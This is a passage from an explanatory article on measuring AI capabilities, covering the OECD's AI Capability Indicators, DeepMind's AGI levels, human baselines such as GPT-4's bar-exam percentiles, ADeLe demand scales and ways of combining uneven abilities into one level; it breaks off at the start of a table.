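The OECD published its AI Capability Indicators on June 3, 2025, as a beta version open to revision. The organization has run PISA, a comparative assessment of 15-year-olds around the world, for 25 years, and its *From PISA to AI* (2025) presents the indicators as groundwork for "a PISA for AI".

The OECD scales took five years to develop. A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed them with OECD staff, and another 25 researchers reviewed them in late 2024. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* (2025) describes two groups of reviewers: one judged whether the whole framework was comprehensive, and the other examined individual scales. This is much more outside scrutiny than OpenAI's stages are known to have had. Reviewers can spot a badly written level, but their review doesn't test whether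 the ratings are reliable.

Six of the nine scales rate language; creativity; problem solving; social interaction; metacognition and critical thinking; and knowledge, learning and memory. The other three rate vision, manipulation (handling objects) and robotic intelligence. The technical report also contains a draft indicator of consciousness, which the OECD left out of the beta release.

The OECD based its scales on human abilities instead of the tasks into which economists who study automation often divide jobs. A modern economy has thousands or tens of thousands of tasks, and most need several abilities at once, so they don't give a clear picture. For example, a teacher who calms a noisy class uses language, social perception and problem solving, and an AI might be good at only one of these. Human abilities are also fairly stable, so the OECD expects its scales to remain useful as AI progresses,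 whereas a benchmark with no human comparison can quickly become obsolete.

The OECD's nine abilities include handling objects and controlling robots, whereas DeepMind's levels don't require physical tasks. The OECD suggests that Level 5 on every scale could serve as a benchmark for human-level general intelligence. A system that wrote, reasoned and learned as well as any person but couldn't pick up a cup would fail this benchmark, though it could still count as an AGI under DeepMind's levels.

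### What the OECD's levels mean

Level 1 covers what AI mastered long ago, such as finding web pages through Google Search. At Level 5, AI can reproduce every aspect of the human ability. Levels 2 to 4 describe the main steps in between. The designers wanted these steps to differ in kind, not just by a few more points on the same test.

The levels are ordered by how hard tasks are for AI, which often differs from how hard they are for people. On the problem-solving scale, Level 2 includes programs that outperform humans at planning logistics. Everyday problems that require common sense don't appear until Level 4, though most adults solve them easily. The OECD accepts that AI at the lower levels is often faster and more accurate than any person.

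DeepMind's Level 5 is for systems that outperform all humans, while the OECD's Level 5 is for AI that matches people in every aspect of an ability. A system that is superhuman at one aspect doesn't move up the OECD's scale if it lacks the others. The OECD may later extend the scales to abilities that people don't have.

The OECD's levels are mainly criterion-referenced, meaning that they describe what AI can do rather than how many people it outperforms. The OECD criticizes DeepMind's top level, outperforming "100% of humans", as abstract and difficult to measure. The OECD's own scales don't entirely avoid this problem, because "all aspects" of human creativity could mean the creativity of an ordinary adult or that of a great composer. It acknowledges that some of its scales compare AI with average people and others with experts.

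### How experts arrive at a rating

On each scale, the experts look for the highest level at which AI performs robustly and reliably. They use formal tests where these exist, along with competitions and analyses of individual systems. Where evidence is missing, they use their own judgement. How much they rely on it varies widely between abilities.

Language has thousands of tests, which researchers usually divide among some 40 types of task. The language scale's designers examined half of those types. Few tests capture the full complexity of social interaction, so that scale's designers compared well-known systems on seven dimensions, including social memory and the ability to read emotions. Creativity has no comprehensive test, and the creativity scale's designers relied on examples of what AI had produced. The upper levels of many scales describe abilities that nobody had yet tested, so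 the experts supplied estimates for those levels.

The social interaction rating of 2 is therefore closer to an informed opinion than a measurement. The language rating is based on far more testing, but the two look equally precise in a table of results.

The OECD also gives two versions of the rule for reaching a level. In the chapter on its method, AI at a given level can reproduce "all aspects" of the ability up to that level. In its *Overview of current AI capabilities* (2025), a system needs only "most aspects" of what the level describes. Suppose a scale has six aspects and AI has reached Level 3 on five of them but only Level 2 on the sixth. The AI would be rated 3 under the "most aspects" rule but 2 under the "all aspects" rule.

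### The ratings of November 2024

The experts finished the ratings in November 2024. The table shows each rating, the systems that best represent it, and the obstacles to reaching the next level.

| Ability | Level | Leading systems | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Language models such as GPT-4o | Sound analytical reasoning, freedom from made-up facts |
| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o; Sony's robot dog AIBO | GPT-4o: a body, an identity, good social perception. AIBO: more advanced problem solving |
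| Problem solving | 2 | Programs that reason with explicit rules | The ability to handle problems described in everyday words |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero | Intentions of its own, the ability to assess its own work |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Language models | The ability to evaluate their own knowledge and integrate unfamiliar information |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Language models and other generative AI | Gradual learning from experience, awareness of gaps in their knowledge |
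| Vision | 3 | Advanced vision systems | Improvement from their own feedback, tolerance of large changes in lighting or objects |
| Manipulation | 2 | Robotic arms in controlled factories | The ability to work in cluttered, changing places with varied objects |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots, industrial automation | Reliable multi-step work and cooperation with people |

The OECD rates the general state of the art, so its nine ratings can come from different systems, and no single machine had all of them. Systems can also reach the same level on one scale for different reasons. GPT-4o and AIBO were both at Level 2 for social interaction, but GPT-4o had a strong social memory and no body, while AIBO had a body and only basic problem-solving skills.

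According to the OECD's comments on particular systems, language models on their own were at Level 3 in late 2024 for language and for knowledge, learning and memory. They were at Level 2 for social interaction, creativity and metacognition. The OECD put them at Level 1 for problem solving because they were unreliable and made up information, although they could read problems in everyday language, which is a Level 3 skill. A policymaker who read the table as a description of ChatGPT would therefore overrate it on creativity and problem solving.

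AlphaZero's Level 3 rating for creativity shows that the OECD's descriptions leave room for different judgments. AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself and found strategies that surprised experts. This fits the OECD's short description of Level 3, which mentions outputs that depart significantly from the training data. The description also mentions integrating ideas across domains, and it is hard to see how a program that plays board games does that. The rating makes sense if surprising results are the main requirement, but another panel could reasonably have chosen Level 2.

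Every rating is a 2 or a 3, which the OECD explains as an indirect result of how it built the scales. Designers put what AI had already achieved at the lower levels and what remained difficult at the upper ones, so the best systems of the time would inevitably be rated near the middle. The similar ratings therefore don't necessarily mean that AI had advanced about equally in all nine abilities. Each rating shows roughly where a field stood between its own past and a future in which AI matches people, so language at Level 3 is not necessarily closer to human ability than manipulation at Level 2.

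Hallucination, the tendency of language models to state false information as fact, shows how the scales can disagree. The knowledge scale's designers expected AI to overcome it at Level 5. The language scale also places critical thinking at Level 5, but the metacognition scale places the critical evaluation of knowledge at Level 3. A single advance that ended hallucination could therefore meet a Level 3 requirement on one scale and a Level 5 requirement on another. The OECD acknowledges that it may need to harmonize the levels in later versions. Until then, averaging the nine levels would mix units of unknown size, on top of the usual problem with averaging ordinal numbers.

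### The language scale, level by level

Yvette Graham, Arthur Graesser and Swen Ribeiro designed the language scale. Its six dimensions are the handling of meaning, from individual words to style; forms of communication, such as text and speech; number of languages; access to knowledge; reasoning; and learning. The table condenses the descriptions in the OECD's full version of the scale.

| Level | Meaning, knowledge and reasoning | Forms and languages | Learning | Typical tasks |
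|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Matches keywords; has no world knowledge and does no reasoning | Text in one language | Follows rules written by people | Keyword search |
| 2 | Produces correct grammar; knows one body of text; solves basic problems | Two forms, in the languages with the most data | Needs retraining, sometimes with a new design | Analyzing the grammar of sentences |
| 3 | Reliably gets the meaning right; draws on several bodies of text; shows some logic and social reasoning | Most forms, in a variety of languages | Improves through extra training after the main training | Scoring essays, classifying texts |
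| 4 | Interprets context; uses knowledge on the scale of the web to analyze complex subjects | All forms, including some languages with little data | Learns continuously, without major changes of design | Dialogue |
| 5 | Captures style, tone and humor; thinks critically with up-to-date knowledge | Can learn any language from a small amount of data | Learns throughout its life, without separate training periods | Describing videos, structured reasoning |

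Apple's assistant Siri is at the low end of Level 2 because it is weaker than ChatGPT in knowledge, reasoning and handling languages. The language models behind ChatGPT are harder to place because progress on the six dimensions is uneven. In 2024, they excelled at accessing knowledge about the world, but they reasoned less reliably and could not keep learning after training.

The last column can't settle such cases because it lists tasks without pass marks. Dialogue is a typical Level 4 task, yet ChatGPT already held dialogues with millions of people and did not receive a 4. A conversation in which the AI sometimes misunderstands is easier than one in which it always grasps the context, but the column doesn't distinguish them. The designers say that tasks correspond only roughly to levels, and that a task's level may change when researchers make its tests harder.

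The OECD officially rated language models at Level 3 for November 2024, although its experts placed them at the threshold between Levels 2 and 3. The OECD explains that the models fell short in some respects but had most of the other aspects of Level 3, which was enough under the "most aspects" rule. "At the threshold" means that they qualified narrowly. The comments on the full scale also describe them as "roughly at level 3".

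According to the OECD, the models were held back because they could not carry out well-formed analytical reasoning, tended to hallucinate, and could not learn dynamically. Hallucination clearly counts against Level 3, whose full description requires a system to get meanings right reliably. Weak analytical reasoning may not, since Level 3 calls only for "some forms" of problem solving and logic. The failure to learn dynamically is a reason to deny the models Level 4, which requires continuous learning, but it should not have counted against Level 3, which allows developers to improve a model through further training.

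Models are hard to place partly because the OECD describes Level 3 in two ways. The shorter description in its overview mentions "advanced logical and social reasoning", which is more demanding than the "some forms" in the full scale. A rater who used the overview and required all aspects would put the models of 2024 at Level 2, while one who used the full scale and required most aspects would put them comfortably at Level 3. They could disagree even while both followed the OECD's published wording and agreed completely about what the models can do.

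### Admitted limits and the planned update

The OECD expects many researchers to disagree with the beta version's ratings or with how it distributed abilities across the levels. It also acknowledges that some of the nine abilities overlap, since social interaction partly depends on language and problem solving, and that the scales don't yet account for groups of AI systems that work together. The OECD's *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* (2025) adds that the indicators are too broad for evaluating specific AI applications.

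The OECD planned to reduce its reliance on occasional expert judgement. It intended to recruit a panel in 2025 and survey its members every month from 2026 about abilities that public tests don't cover. It also planned to identify levels that lack good tests and to begin developing new tests in 2027. These would help most on scales like social interaction, where current ratings depend on a few examples.

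The first update of the ratings was due at the beginning of 2026, but no revised ratings seem to have appeared by October. In the European Commission's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*, an online notice that drew comments in February 2026, the OECD's team still called the indicators a beta version and listed updating them as a priority for the year. In April, as part of the OECD's continuing work on jobs, its conference session *AI’s Implications for work* (2026) introduced a database on what AI means for different occupations. *The OECD AI exposure measure* (2026) maps the nine indicators to what each occupation requires.

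The delay makes the Level 1 rating of language models for problem solving one of the most likely to be out of date. Developers built newer "reasoning" models to work through a problem in steps before answering, which the language models that the OECD rated did poorly. In late 2024 the experts considered an early reasoning model, the preview of OpenAI's o1, and judged it still too brittle for Level 3 in problem solving. The OECD left later reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, to the next edition.

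## Which humans is a machine compared with?

A percentile is a position within a group of people, so the same test score can put a system at a different level when the group changes. Suppose 200 of 1,000 adults can read music, and all of them outscore the other 800 on a sight-reading test. A system that matches the median music reader outscores 100 of the 200 and all 800 others, so it is at the 50th percentile of music readers and the 90th percentile of all adults. A system at the 90th percentile of music readers outscores 180 of them and the same 800, which puts it at the 98th percentile of all adults.

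In general, if a share s of adults has a skill and a system is at percentile P among those adults, its percentile among all adults is 100(1 − s) + sP. The table applies DeepMind's thresholds (the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles) to both groups in the example.

| Percentile of skilled adults | Percentile of all adults | Level against skilled adults | Level against all adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25th | 85th | Emerging | Competent |
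| 50th | 90th | Competent | Expert |
| 90th | 98th | Expert | Expert |
| 95th | 99th | Expert | Exceptional |

The rarer the skill, the more the choice of group matters. If only 2 percent of adults could read music, the median skilled adult would be at the 99th percentile of all adults, so the same performance would be Competent compared with skilled adults and Exceptional compared with all adults. This assumes that everyone who has the skill outscores everyone who doesn't. If some untrained people outscore trained ones, the difference between the two percentiles is smaller. For a skill that nearly everyone has, such as recognizing faces, the two groups are almost the same.

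### The groups inside DeepMind's levels

Morris and colleagues compare a machine with unskilled people at Level 1 (Emerging) and with skilled adults at Level 2, so the amount of progress between the two levels depends on the task. Someone who knows no Hungarian can't translate a Hungarian letter, so a program that gets a few words right is already somewhat better than an unskilled person. It stays at Emerging until it matches the median adult who can translate Hungarian, and almost the whole history of machine translation would fit inside that level.

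Morris and colleagues also don't make clear who counts as skilled. For English writing, they count all literate, fluent adults, a much larger group than people who write for a living, and they don't define a group for drawing. They rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it draws better than most people. But in a population like the one in the example, a program could draw better than the 800 adults who never learned to draw and worse than all 200 who did, which would make it Emerging by the skilled-adult standard.

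Because the skilled group changes with every task, a Competent AGI has to match the median accountant at accounting and the median translator at translation. No single person could do this, so "Competent AGI" requires far more than an average person's ability, even though its threshold is the 50th percentile.

Morris and colleagues leave open whether the people a machine is compared with may use tools. Their example is a self-driving car. A buyer who wants to know if the car is safe enough would learn little from a comparison with a driver who has no modern safety aids, since the realistic alternative is a driver who has them. They suggest that the answer may depend on the task. Allowing spreadsheets, for example, raises the standard a great deal for accounting but hardly at all for writing a novel.

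### One sample for every ability

In their 2026 proposal for testing ten separate abilities, Burnell and colleagues replace the skilled adults with a single group, a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, the equivalent of an American high-school diploma. They want a broad sample because they are interested in the full range of human ability, but they limit it to educated adults because real work draws on knowledge that people usually develop by adulthood and improve through formal schooling. The people and the AI systems would get the same instructions, response format and access to tools.

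A single sample suits abilities that everyone has to some degree, such as memory and attention, but works less well for specialized knowledge. If 20 percent of the sample can read music, the median person can't, so a system can beat the median at sight-reading without being able to read music. A system above the median on all ten abilities therefore might not be a Competent AGI under the earlier scheme. The proposal also leaves open whether the sample should represent one country or the world, which could change the results because a diploma reflects different schooling in different places.

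Equal access to tools is hard to arrange too. Burnell and colleagues want to test an AI system together with its built-in tools, because separating them from the model is increasingly impractical and results without them would not show how the system performs in use. But psychologists usually restrict the tools people can use during a test. If a chatbot has a built-in calculator and the people don't, the comparison partly measures access to a calculator.

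### Better than everyone

DeepMind's top level requires a system to outperform all humans, but nobody can test all humans. A random sample gives a good estimate of the population's median score but a much poorer estimate of its highest. The median of 1,000 randomly chosen adults will fall between about the 47th and 53rd percentiles of the population 19 times out of 20. The same sample has only about a 10 percent chance of including anyone from the top one in 10,000, and one exceptional participant can raise the highest score considerably.

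Burnell and colleagues mention this difficulty in a footnote. They considered requiring a system to reach the highest score in the sample on every ability, but note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. They instead describe a system at the 99th percentile on all ten abilities, and add that even this would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample is likely to capture everything people can do.

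The best human is easier to identify in competitive games than in most cognitive tasks, which have no world championship. Chess players have competed to be world champion for more than a century, so a program that reliably beats the champion probably outperforms every human. A test can also be too easy to show whether a system is better than the best people, because no system can score higher than people who get full marks.

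### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had scored around the top 10 percent of test takers on a simulated version of the Uniform Bar Examination, which many American states use to license lawyers. The organization that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles. According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the researchers who first studied GPT-4's score had compared it with results from the February 2019 Illinois bar exam. Most people who take the exam in February failed it in July, and repeat takers tend to score lower than first-time takers.

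Eric Martínez, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, kept GPT-4's reported score of 298 and changed the comparison group. The table gives his approximate percentiles.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test takers | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July test takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
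| Those who passed | 48th | 69th | 15th |

Martínez says in the New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* that GPT-4 is most accurately compared with first-time test takers, or with those who passed if the percentile is meant to show how it compares with an actual lawyer. By DeepMind's thresholds, GPT-4's performance on the exam would be Expert against the February group, Competent against first-time test takers, and just short of Competent against those who passed. The passing group is arguably the right comparison for a scheme based on skilled adults.

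The lower rows of the table are estimates. Martínez had no individual scores for first-time test takers, so he assumed their scores followed a bell curve and estimated its shape from published averages, score distributions and pass rates. He gave the 48th percentile in his summary but about the 45th in his detailed results. For the essays, he approximated the passing group by excluding everyone with an essay score below 135, half the usual pass mark of 270. A candidate can pass with a lower essay score by doing well on the multiple-choice questions, so the 15th percentile is an especially rough estimate.

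When he repeated the multiple-choice test, GPT-4 got almost the same share of questions right as before. But he also questioned the essay score, because the graders had no official training and had compared GPT-4's answers with examples of good ones instead of using the official scoring guide. If their marks were 9 points too generous, GPT-4's essays would fall from the 42nd percentile of first-time test takers to the 24th. VnExpress reported that the original researchers rejected his conclusion about the percentile.

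### What counts as a human baseline

A human baseline is a set of people's results on a test that researchers use as a standard for AI. In a 2025 position paper, Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed such baselines and called for more rigor and transparency. According to Romero and colleagues, who include Wei, the review found widespread flaws. Many samples were small or consisted of whoever was easiest to recruit. People and models sometimes answered different sets of questions, and researchers often didn't report how uncertain the human results were.

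Three benchmarks from 2026 show how much the word "human" can cover.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Who sets the human standard | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TasteVal* (2026) | Judgement in choosing and interpreting experiments | 24 researchers with relevant experience, from organizations such as OpenAI and the University of Oxford | Best result of at least two people on each task |
| *SciPredict* (2026) | Predicting the results of scientific experiments | Specialists matched to their subjects, 74.4 percent with doctorates | Each person answers twice, with background information the second time |
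| *GAIN* (2026) | Decisions about whether to follow a norm at the expense of a goal | Online workers aged 23 or older with work experience | Seven people decide on each of 1,200 scenarios |

All three groups are reasonable for their purpose. Few online workers could judge an experiment in machine learning, and a panel of professors might not show how ordinary employees treat workplace rules. But the "human baseline" that an AI beats on *GAIN* comes from very different people than the one on *TasteVal*.

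A human baseline depends on how people are tested as well as on who they are. Taking the best of several attempts, as *TasteVal* does, sets a higher standard than taking the average. The better of two experts drawn at random will on average be at about the 67th percentile of experts, and the best of three at about the 75th. *TasteVal*'s experts also spent 4 to 16 hours studying the field before they began, and had the same AI model to write their code as the systems they were compared with. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. Careless participants can make a baseline too low, so *GAIN* included dummy scenarios that told people which answer to choose, to identify anyone who wasn't reading.

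Readers can allow for these differences if they know about them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI on chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited. It also asks developers to describe the resources people could use and any differences between the human and AI tests. Developers without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical. These details let readers work out which group a percentile refers to, though they don't make a poor sample representative.

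### Rating the question first

Another approach is to rate how demanding each question is before comparing anyone's answers. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, created 18 scales for doing this, known as ADeLe. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two measure how unusual a question is and how long it takes, both of which can make it harder without requiring more ability. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above, with three example questions at every level.

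One of the paper's examples is the Sally-Anne test, a psychological test for children. Sally puts a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. The child has to say where Sally will look for it. The test may be at level 4 on the scale for understanding other minds, but it is at level 0 for quantitative reasoning because it involves no numbers.

Zhou and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales. They checked the scales by having five people rate a sample of the questions. Agreement among the five averaged 0.83 on an index where 0.7 is generally considered good, and GPT-4o's ratings were close to the consensus the five reached after discussion. This is evidence that the ratings are reliable, but not that they are accurate.

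An AI system's ability on a scale is the level at which it has a 50 percent chance of success, on questions that make no higher demand on any other scale. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from Meta, scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science and averaged 62 percent on the questions used for that estimate. If the test had contained many more copies of the level 5 questions, the average would have dropped below 40 percent, but the ability score would still have been 4.3. Unlike a ranking, the score also stays the same when other models are added to the comparison. The scales predicted success on unfamiliar tasks better than the alternatives Zhou and colleagues tried, which gives the scales some predictive validity.

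Zhou and colleagues space their levels by the estimated share of people who can answer questions at each one. They thought of the knowledge scales as stages of education, from elementary school to graduate school, and looked at how many people complete each stage. They estimated that roughly one person in 10^(l−1) can answer a question at level l, which is one in ten at level 2 and one in a hundred at level 3. They then used this as a rule of thumb for every scale, without testing people on the questions.

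### Tying the levels to the world's population

Romero and colleagues set out to replace that rule of thumb with data. In their formula, L = −log_B(p), p is the share of the world's population that would answer a question correctly. With B = 10, a share of 10 percent gives level 1.0, and a share of 2 percent gives about level 1.7. If the adults in the music example were the whole population, a question that only the better half of skilled adults could answer would be at level 1.0, and one that only the best tenth of them could answer would be at about level 1.7.

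The formula uses the same reference population for every task. Romero and colleagues compare this with agreeing on the length of a meter, which people can then use to measure anyone's height. Researchers could likewise place 15-year-olds, lawyers or AI systems on one scale. They would still need to define "human level". Half the world's population can answer a question at level 0.3, but Romero and colleagues note that this population includes babies and people with cognitive decline. A system that matches the population's median may be less capable than a typical healthy adult.

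For data, they used published questions that need no pictures, along with the share of people who had answered each one correctly. The questions came from five sources:

- PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds, with 64 questions in mathematics, reading and science;
- TIMSS, an international test of schoolchildren in mathematics and science, with 300 questions;
- ICAR, a free collection of cognitive tests, with 25 questions on reasoning;
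- UK Biobank, a health study of British adults aged 40 to 69, with 13 questions to answer in two minutes;
- ReliabilityBench, with 401 questions answered by 189 people in Britain and the United States.

None of these samples represents the world's population, so Romero and colleagues asked five language models to adjust the results. For example, 19 percent of PISA students could calculate a man's walking speed from the length of his steps. The models received the question, that percentage and a description of the students, and had to estimate what percentage of people worldwide could answer the question correctly in 2025. They were told to consider factors such as age, education, health and forgetting.

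The results show that steps on the original scales differ in size. The researchers compared each question's ADeLe level with the models' estimate of how many people could answer it, and calculated a separate base for each group of scales. The base is the factor by which the share of people who succeed shrinks with each step up.

| Scale | Base | Reduction in successful people from level 1 to level 5 |
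|---|---|---|
| Volume (time needed) | 32 | About 1,000,000 times |
| Attention | 17 | About 87,000 times |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | About 2,000 times |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | About 670 times |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 1.7 | About 9 times |
| Comprehension and expression | 1.6 | About 7 times |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | About 2.5 times |

If these bases are right, reaching level 5 in comprehension is far less rare among people than reaching level 5 in attention. Zhou and colleagues intended the levels to be comparable across scales, so this would be a serious correction. But each base comes from a straight line fitted to at most five averages, one per level, and some of the lines fit poorly. On the scale for understanding other minds, the line slopes the wrong way, which would mean that more demanding questions are easier. Romero and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of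 examples at levels 3 and 4.

### Can language models stand in for the world?

Romero and colleagues tested the adjustment on cases where they knew the answer. They gave the models the results of a subgroup, such as women or the students of one country, and asked for the results of the full sample.

| Test | Average error, in percentage points | Correlation with the true results |
|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 3 to 4 | 0.92 to 0.98 |
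| PISA | 9 to 11 | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| TIMSS | 12 to 16 | 0.53 to 0.71 |

A simple alternative is to assume that the full sample did exactly as well as the subgroup. On ICAR, this gives an average error of 6.8 points, so the models helped. On TIMSS, it gives an error of 12.9 points and a correlation of 0.83. Only two of the five models had a smaller error, and all five had a lower correlation. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers averaged the simple method's results over subgroups but pooled the models' results. Still, it gives little reason to trust the models on TIMSS.

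The errors on TIMSS also differed between groups of countries. The correlation was about 0.59 for one cluster, which included the United States, England and Australia. It was about 0.02 for another, which included Singapore, South Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia, so the models' estimates there had almost no relation to which questions were hard. Romero and colleagues regard this as a useful measure of cultural distance. But it is a serious weakness in a scale meant to represent the world, since most people live outside the countries where the method worked best.

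Even the good results on ICAR don't validate the estimates for the world. The subgroups were part of the samples the models had to predict, and everyone in those samples had taken the test. Extrapolating from 15-year-old students to all of humanity is a much bigger step, and the researchers had no worldwide results to check it against. The models' estimates also differed from one another. On ICAR, DeepSeek v3.1's estimates for the world differed from the actual sample's results by 17 points on average, and Grok 3's by 34. Some difference from the sample is expected, but that doesn't explain the gap between the models, since both were estimating results for the whole world.

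Small errors matter most at the upper levels because the scale is logarithmic. If one person in 10,000 can answer a question, it belongs at level 4, but a model that overestimates that share by 3 percentage points would put it at level 1.5. Errors may be smaller on very hard questions, but a model would have to be accurate to within a few thousandths of a percentage point to place this one reliably. Testing a few thousand people from different continents on the same questions would show how accurate the estimates are for ordinary levels. It would show little about level 4, because a sample of 5,000 would probably not include anyone who knew the answer.

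### Is it a ratio scale?

Both research teams claim a ratio scale, on which a question at level 4 is twice as demanding as one at level 2. Romero and colleagues' formula has the required mathematical form, because everyone can answer a question at level 0, which makes the zero non-arbitrary, and changing the base multiplies every level by the same number. But the levels measure how rare it is for a person to be able to answer a question. If one person in 100 can answer the level 2 question, one in 10,000 can answer the level 4 question. That difference in rarity doesn't show that the harder question takes twice as much ability.

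The zero point also differs between versions of the scale. Romero and colleagues add 0.5 to every level when they calculate the bases, and Zhou and colleagues' rule of thumb amounts to adding 1. The same two questions are then at levels 2.5 and 4.5, or 3 and 5, so the harder one is no longer at twice the level of the easier one. Adding a constant preserves an interval scale but not a ratio scale.

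Zhou and colleagues offer another interpretation, in which doubling the level halves the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). This conflicts with the curves they fit to the results, on which the log-odds fall by the same amount with every level. Llama 3.1's log-odds reach zero at level 4.3, its ability, so they are proportional to 2.3 at level 2 and 0.3 at level 4. Doubling the level therefore reduces them to about an eighth of their value at level 2, rather than half.

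They acknowledge that the written descriptions form an ordinal scale from 0 to 5 and that the ratings are whole numbers. They defend treating the numbers as more than ranks partly on the grounds that researchers often do so when a scale has at least five levels. The calibration by Romero and colleagues gives a reason to doubt this, because on their line for knowledge, a level 0 question would be too hard for about half the world's population, even though it is supposed to require no knowledge and make no other demands. The value at 0 is extrapolated from levels 1 to 5, but a ratio scale needs a reliable zero.

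## How do uneven abilities become one level?

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 full marks for mathematics and none for storing new information in long-term memory. People's abilities vary too, but someone who can do calculus can nearly always remember what happened yesterday. Researchers call a profile as uneven as GPT-5's "jagged". Giving such a system a single level requires a rule for combining the results, and the choice of rule can change the level.

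### One system at three levels

Suppose a system scores at the 95th percentile of skilled adults on nine of ten abilities and at the 20th on the tenth, memory. The table applies three rules to these scores, using DeepMind's thresholds of the 50th percentile for Competent, the 90th for Expert and the 99th for Exceptional.

| Rule | Result | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Every ability must reach the threshold | The lowest ability is at the 20th percentile | Emerging |
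| 90 percent of abilities must reach the threshold | Nine of the ten are at the 95th percentile | Expert |
| The average percentile must reach the threshold | (9 × 95 + 20) / 10 = 87.5 | Competent |

Morris and colleagues' rule, which requires "most" tasks, is closest to the second row, but they don't specify what share counts as "most". All three raters in this example would agree about every test result but disagree about the level.

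Anyone who requires a system to be good enough at every ability assumes that each ability is essential and that no strength can make up for a weakness. This is reasonable if the system will run an office alone, because an office manager who forgets every conversation overnight can't do the job. The requirement is harder to defend if the weak ability is keeping a musical beat. It also magnifies measurement errors. If a system is good enough at all ten abilities, but each test has a 10 percent chance of wrongly failing it, the system will pass all ten tests only about 35 percent of the time (0.9^10, if the errors are independent).

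The 90 percent rule treats abilities as interchangeable and ignores the size of a failure, so the system would still be Expert if its memory were at the 1st percentile. The result also depends on how the designers divide the mind into abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues split long-term memory into storage and retrieval. If the rater did the same and the system was weak at both, it would pass nine of eleven abilities, or 82 percent. Competent and Expert both require 90 percent, so the system would fall to Emerging even though it had not changed.

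Averaging assumes that strengths can offset weaknesses, which is called compensability. It also assumes that all percentile points represent equal differences in ability. If people's abilities follow a bell curve, the step from the 94th to the 99th percentile is about six times as large, in standard deviations, as the step from the 50th to the 55th. A rater who converts the ten percentiles into standard deviations before averaging gets 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, or the 92nd percentile, which makes the system Expert rather than Competent.

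Makers of intelligence tests usually rank a person's combined score among other people's combined scores instead. This favors the system, because few people are far above average at nearly everything. If each pair of abilities correlates at 0.5 among people, the system's combined score is at about the 97th percentile. If the abilities are uncorrelated, it is above the 99.99th, which would make the system Exceptional. The method needs people who have taken all ten tests, so it doesn't work for a scheme that compares the system with a different group of skilled adults on each ability.

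### When one level would be enough

If the levels formed a cumulative scale, reporting a single level would lose no information, because readers could infer all of a system's other results from the highest level it passed. Height works this way, since anyone taller than 180 centimeters is also taller than 170.

In the 1940s, the sociologist Louis Guttman developed a test of whether a set of questions forms such a scale. The researcher gives every question to every person, then counts the responses that would have to change for everyone to fit a cumulative pattern. The measure of fit is

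reproducibility = 1 − errors / responses

and by convention it should be at least 0.90. The table shows how this would work with five imaginary AI systems and a test for each of four levels.

| System | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | 0 |
| B | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | 1 |
| C | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail | 1 |
| D | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail | 1 |
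| E | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | 0 |

System B has one error because changing its result at either Level 3 or Level 4 would make its pattern cumulative. The five systems have 3 errors in 20 responses, so reproducibility is 1 − 3/20 = 0.85, which is below the conventional minimum. A stricter method counts every difference between a system's results and the pattern predicted by its number of passes. B passed three tests, so it should have passed the first three, but its results differ from that prediction at Levels 3 and 4. This method gives 6 errors across the five systems and a reproducibility of 0.70.

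A high reproducibility figure can also be misleading. If nine systems in ten pass each test and errors are counted the first way, reproducibility can't fall below 0.90, even if the failures are scattered at random. Later statisticians therefore devised scalability coefficients, which compare the number of errors with the number expected by chance.

Nobody appears to have published a test like Guttman's for any set of AI levels. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) uses similar statistics, but to find faulty questions within benchmarks. Research on human learners has gone further. *MOOCs Meet Measurement Theory* (2015) describes an algorithm that picks out topics in online courses so that learners' responses fit a Guttman scale. The researchers then asked people to rank the topics by difficulty, and the course coordinator's ranking correlated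 at 0.8 with the algorithm's.

A similar study of AI would have to test every system at every level, because a rater who stops at a system's first failure won't find out whether it could have passed a higher level. This would be pointless for DeepMind's thresholds on a single ability, since anything above the 90th percentile is also above the 50th, but informative for OpenAI's stages, where a self-driving car already seems to reach the third without the first two. The study could also show whether AI systems gain different abilities in a consistent order.

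### Ten domains and an average

Hendrycks and colleagues, a group of 33 researchers led by the Center for AI Safety, define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of statistical work on human test scores. The theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities, and those into narrow ones. The researchers chose ten broad domains, scored each out of 10 points and added up the scores, so that a total of 100 points means AGI.

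| Domain | Example task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
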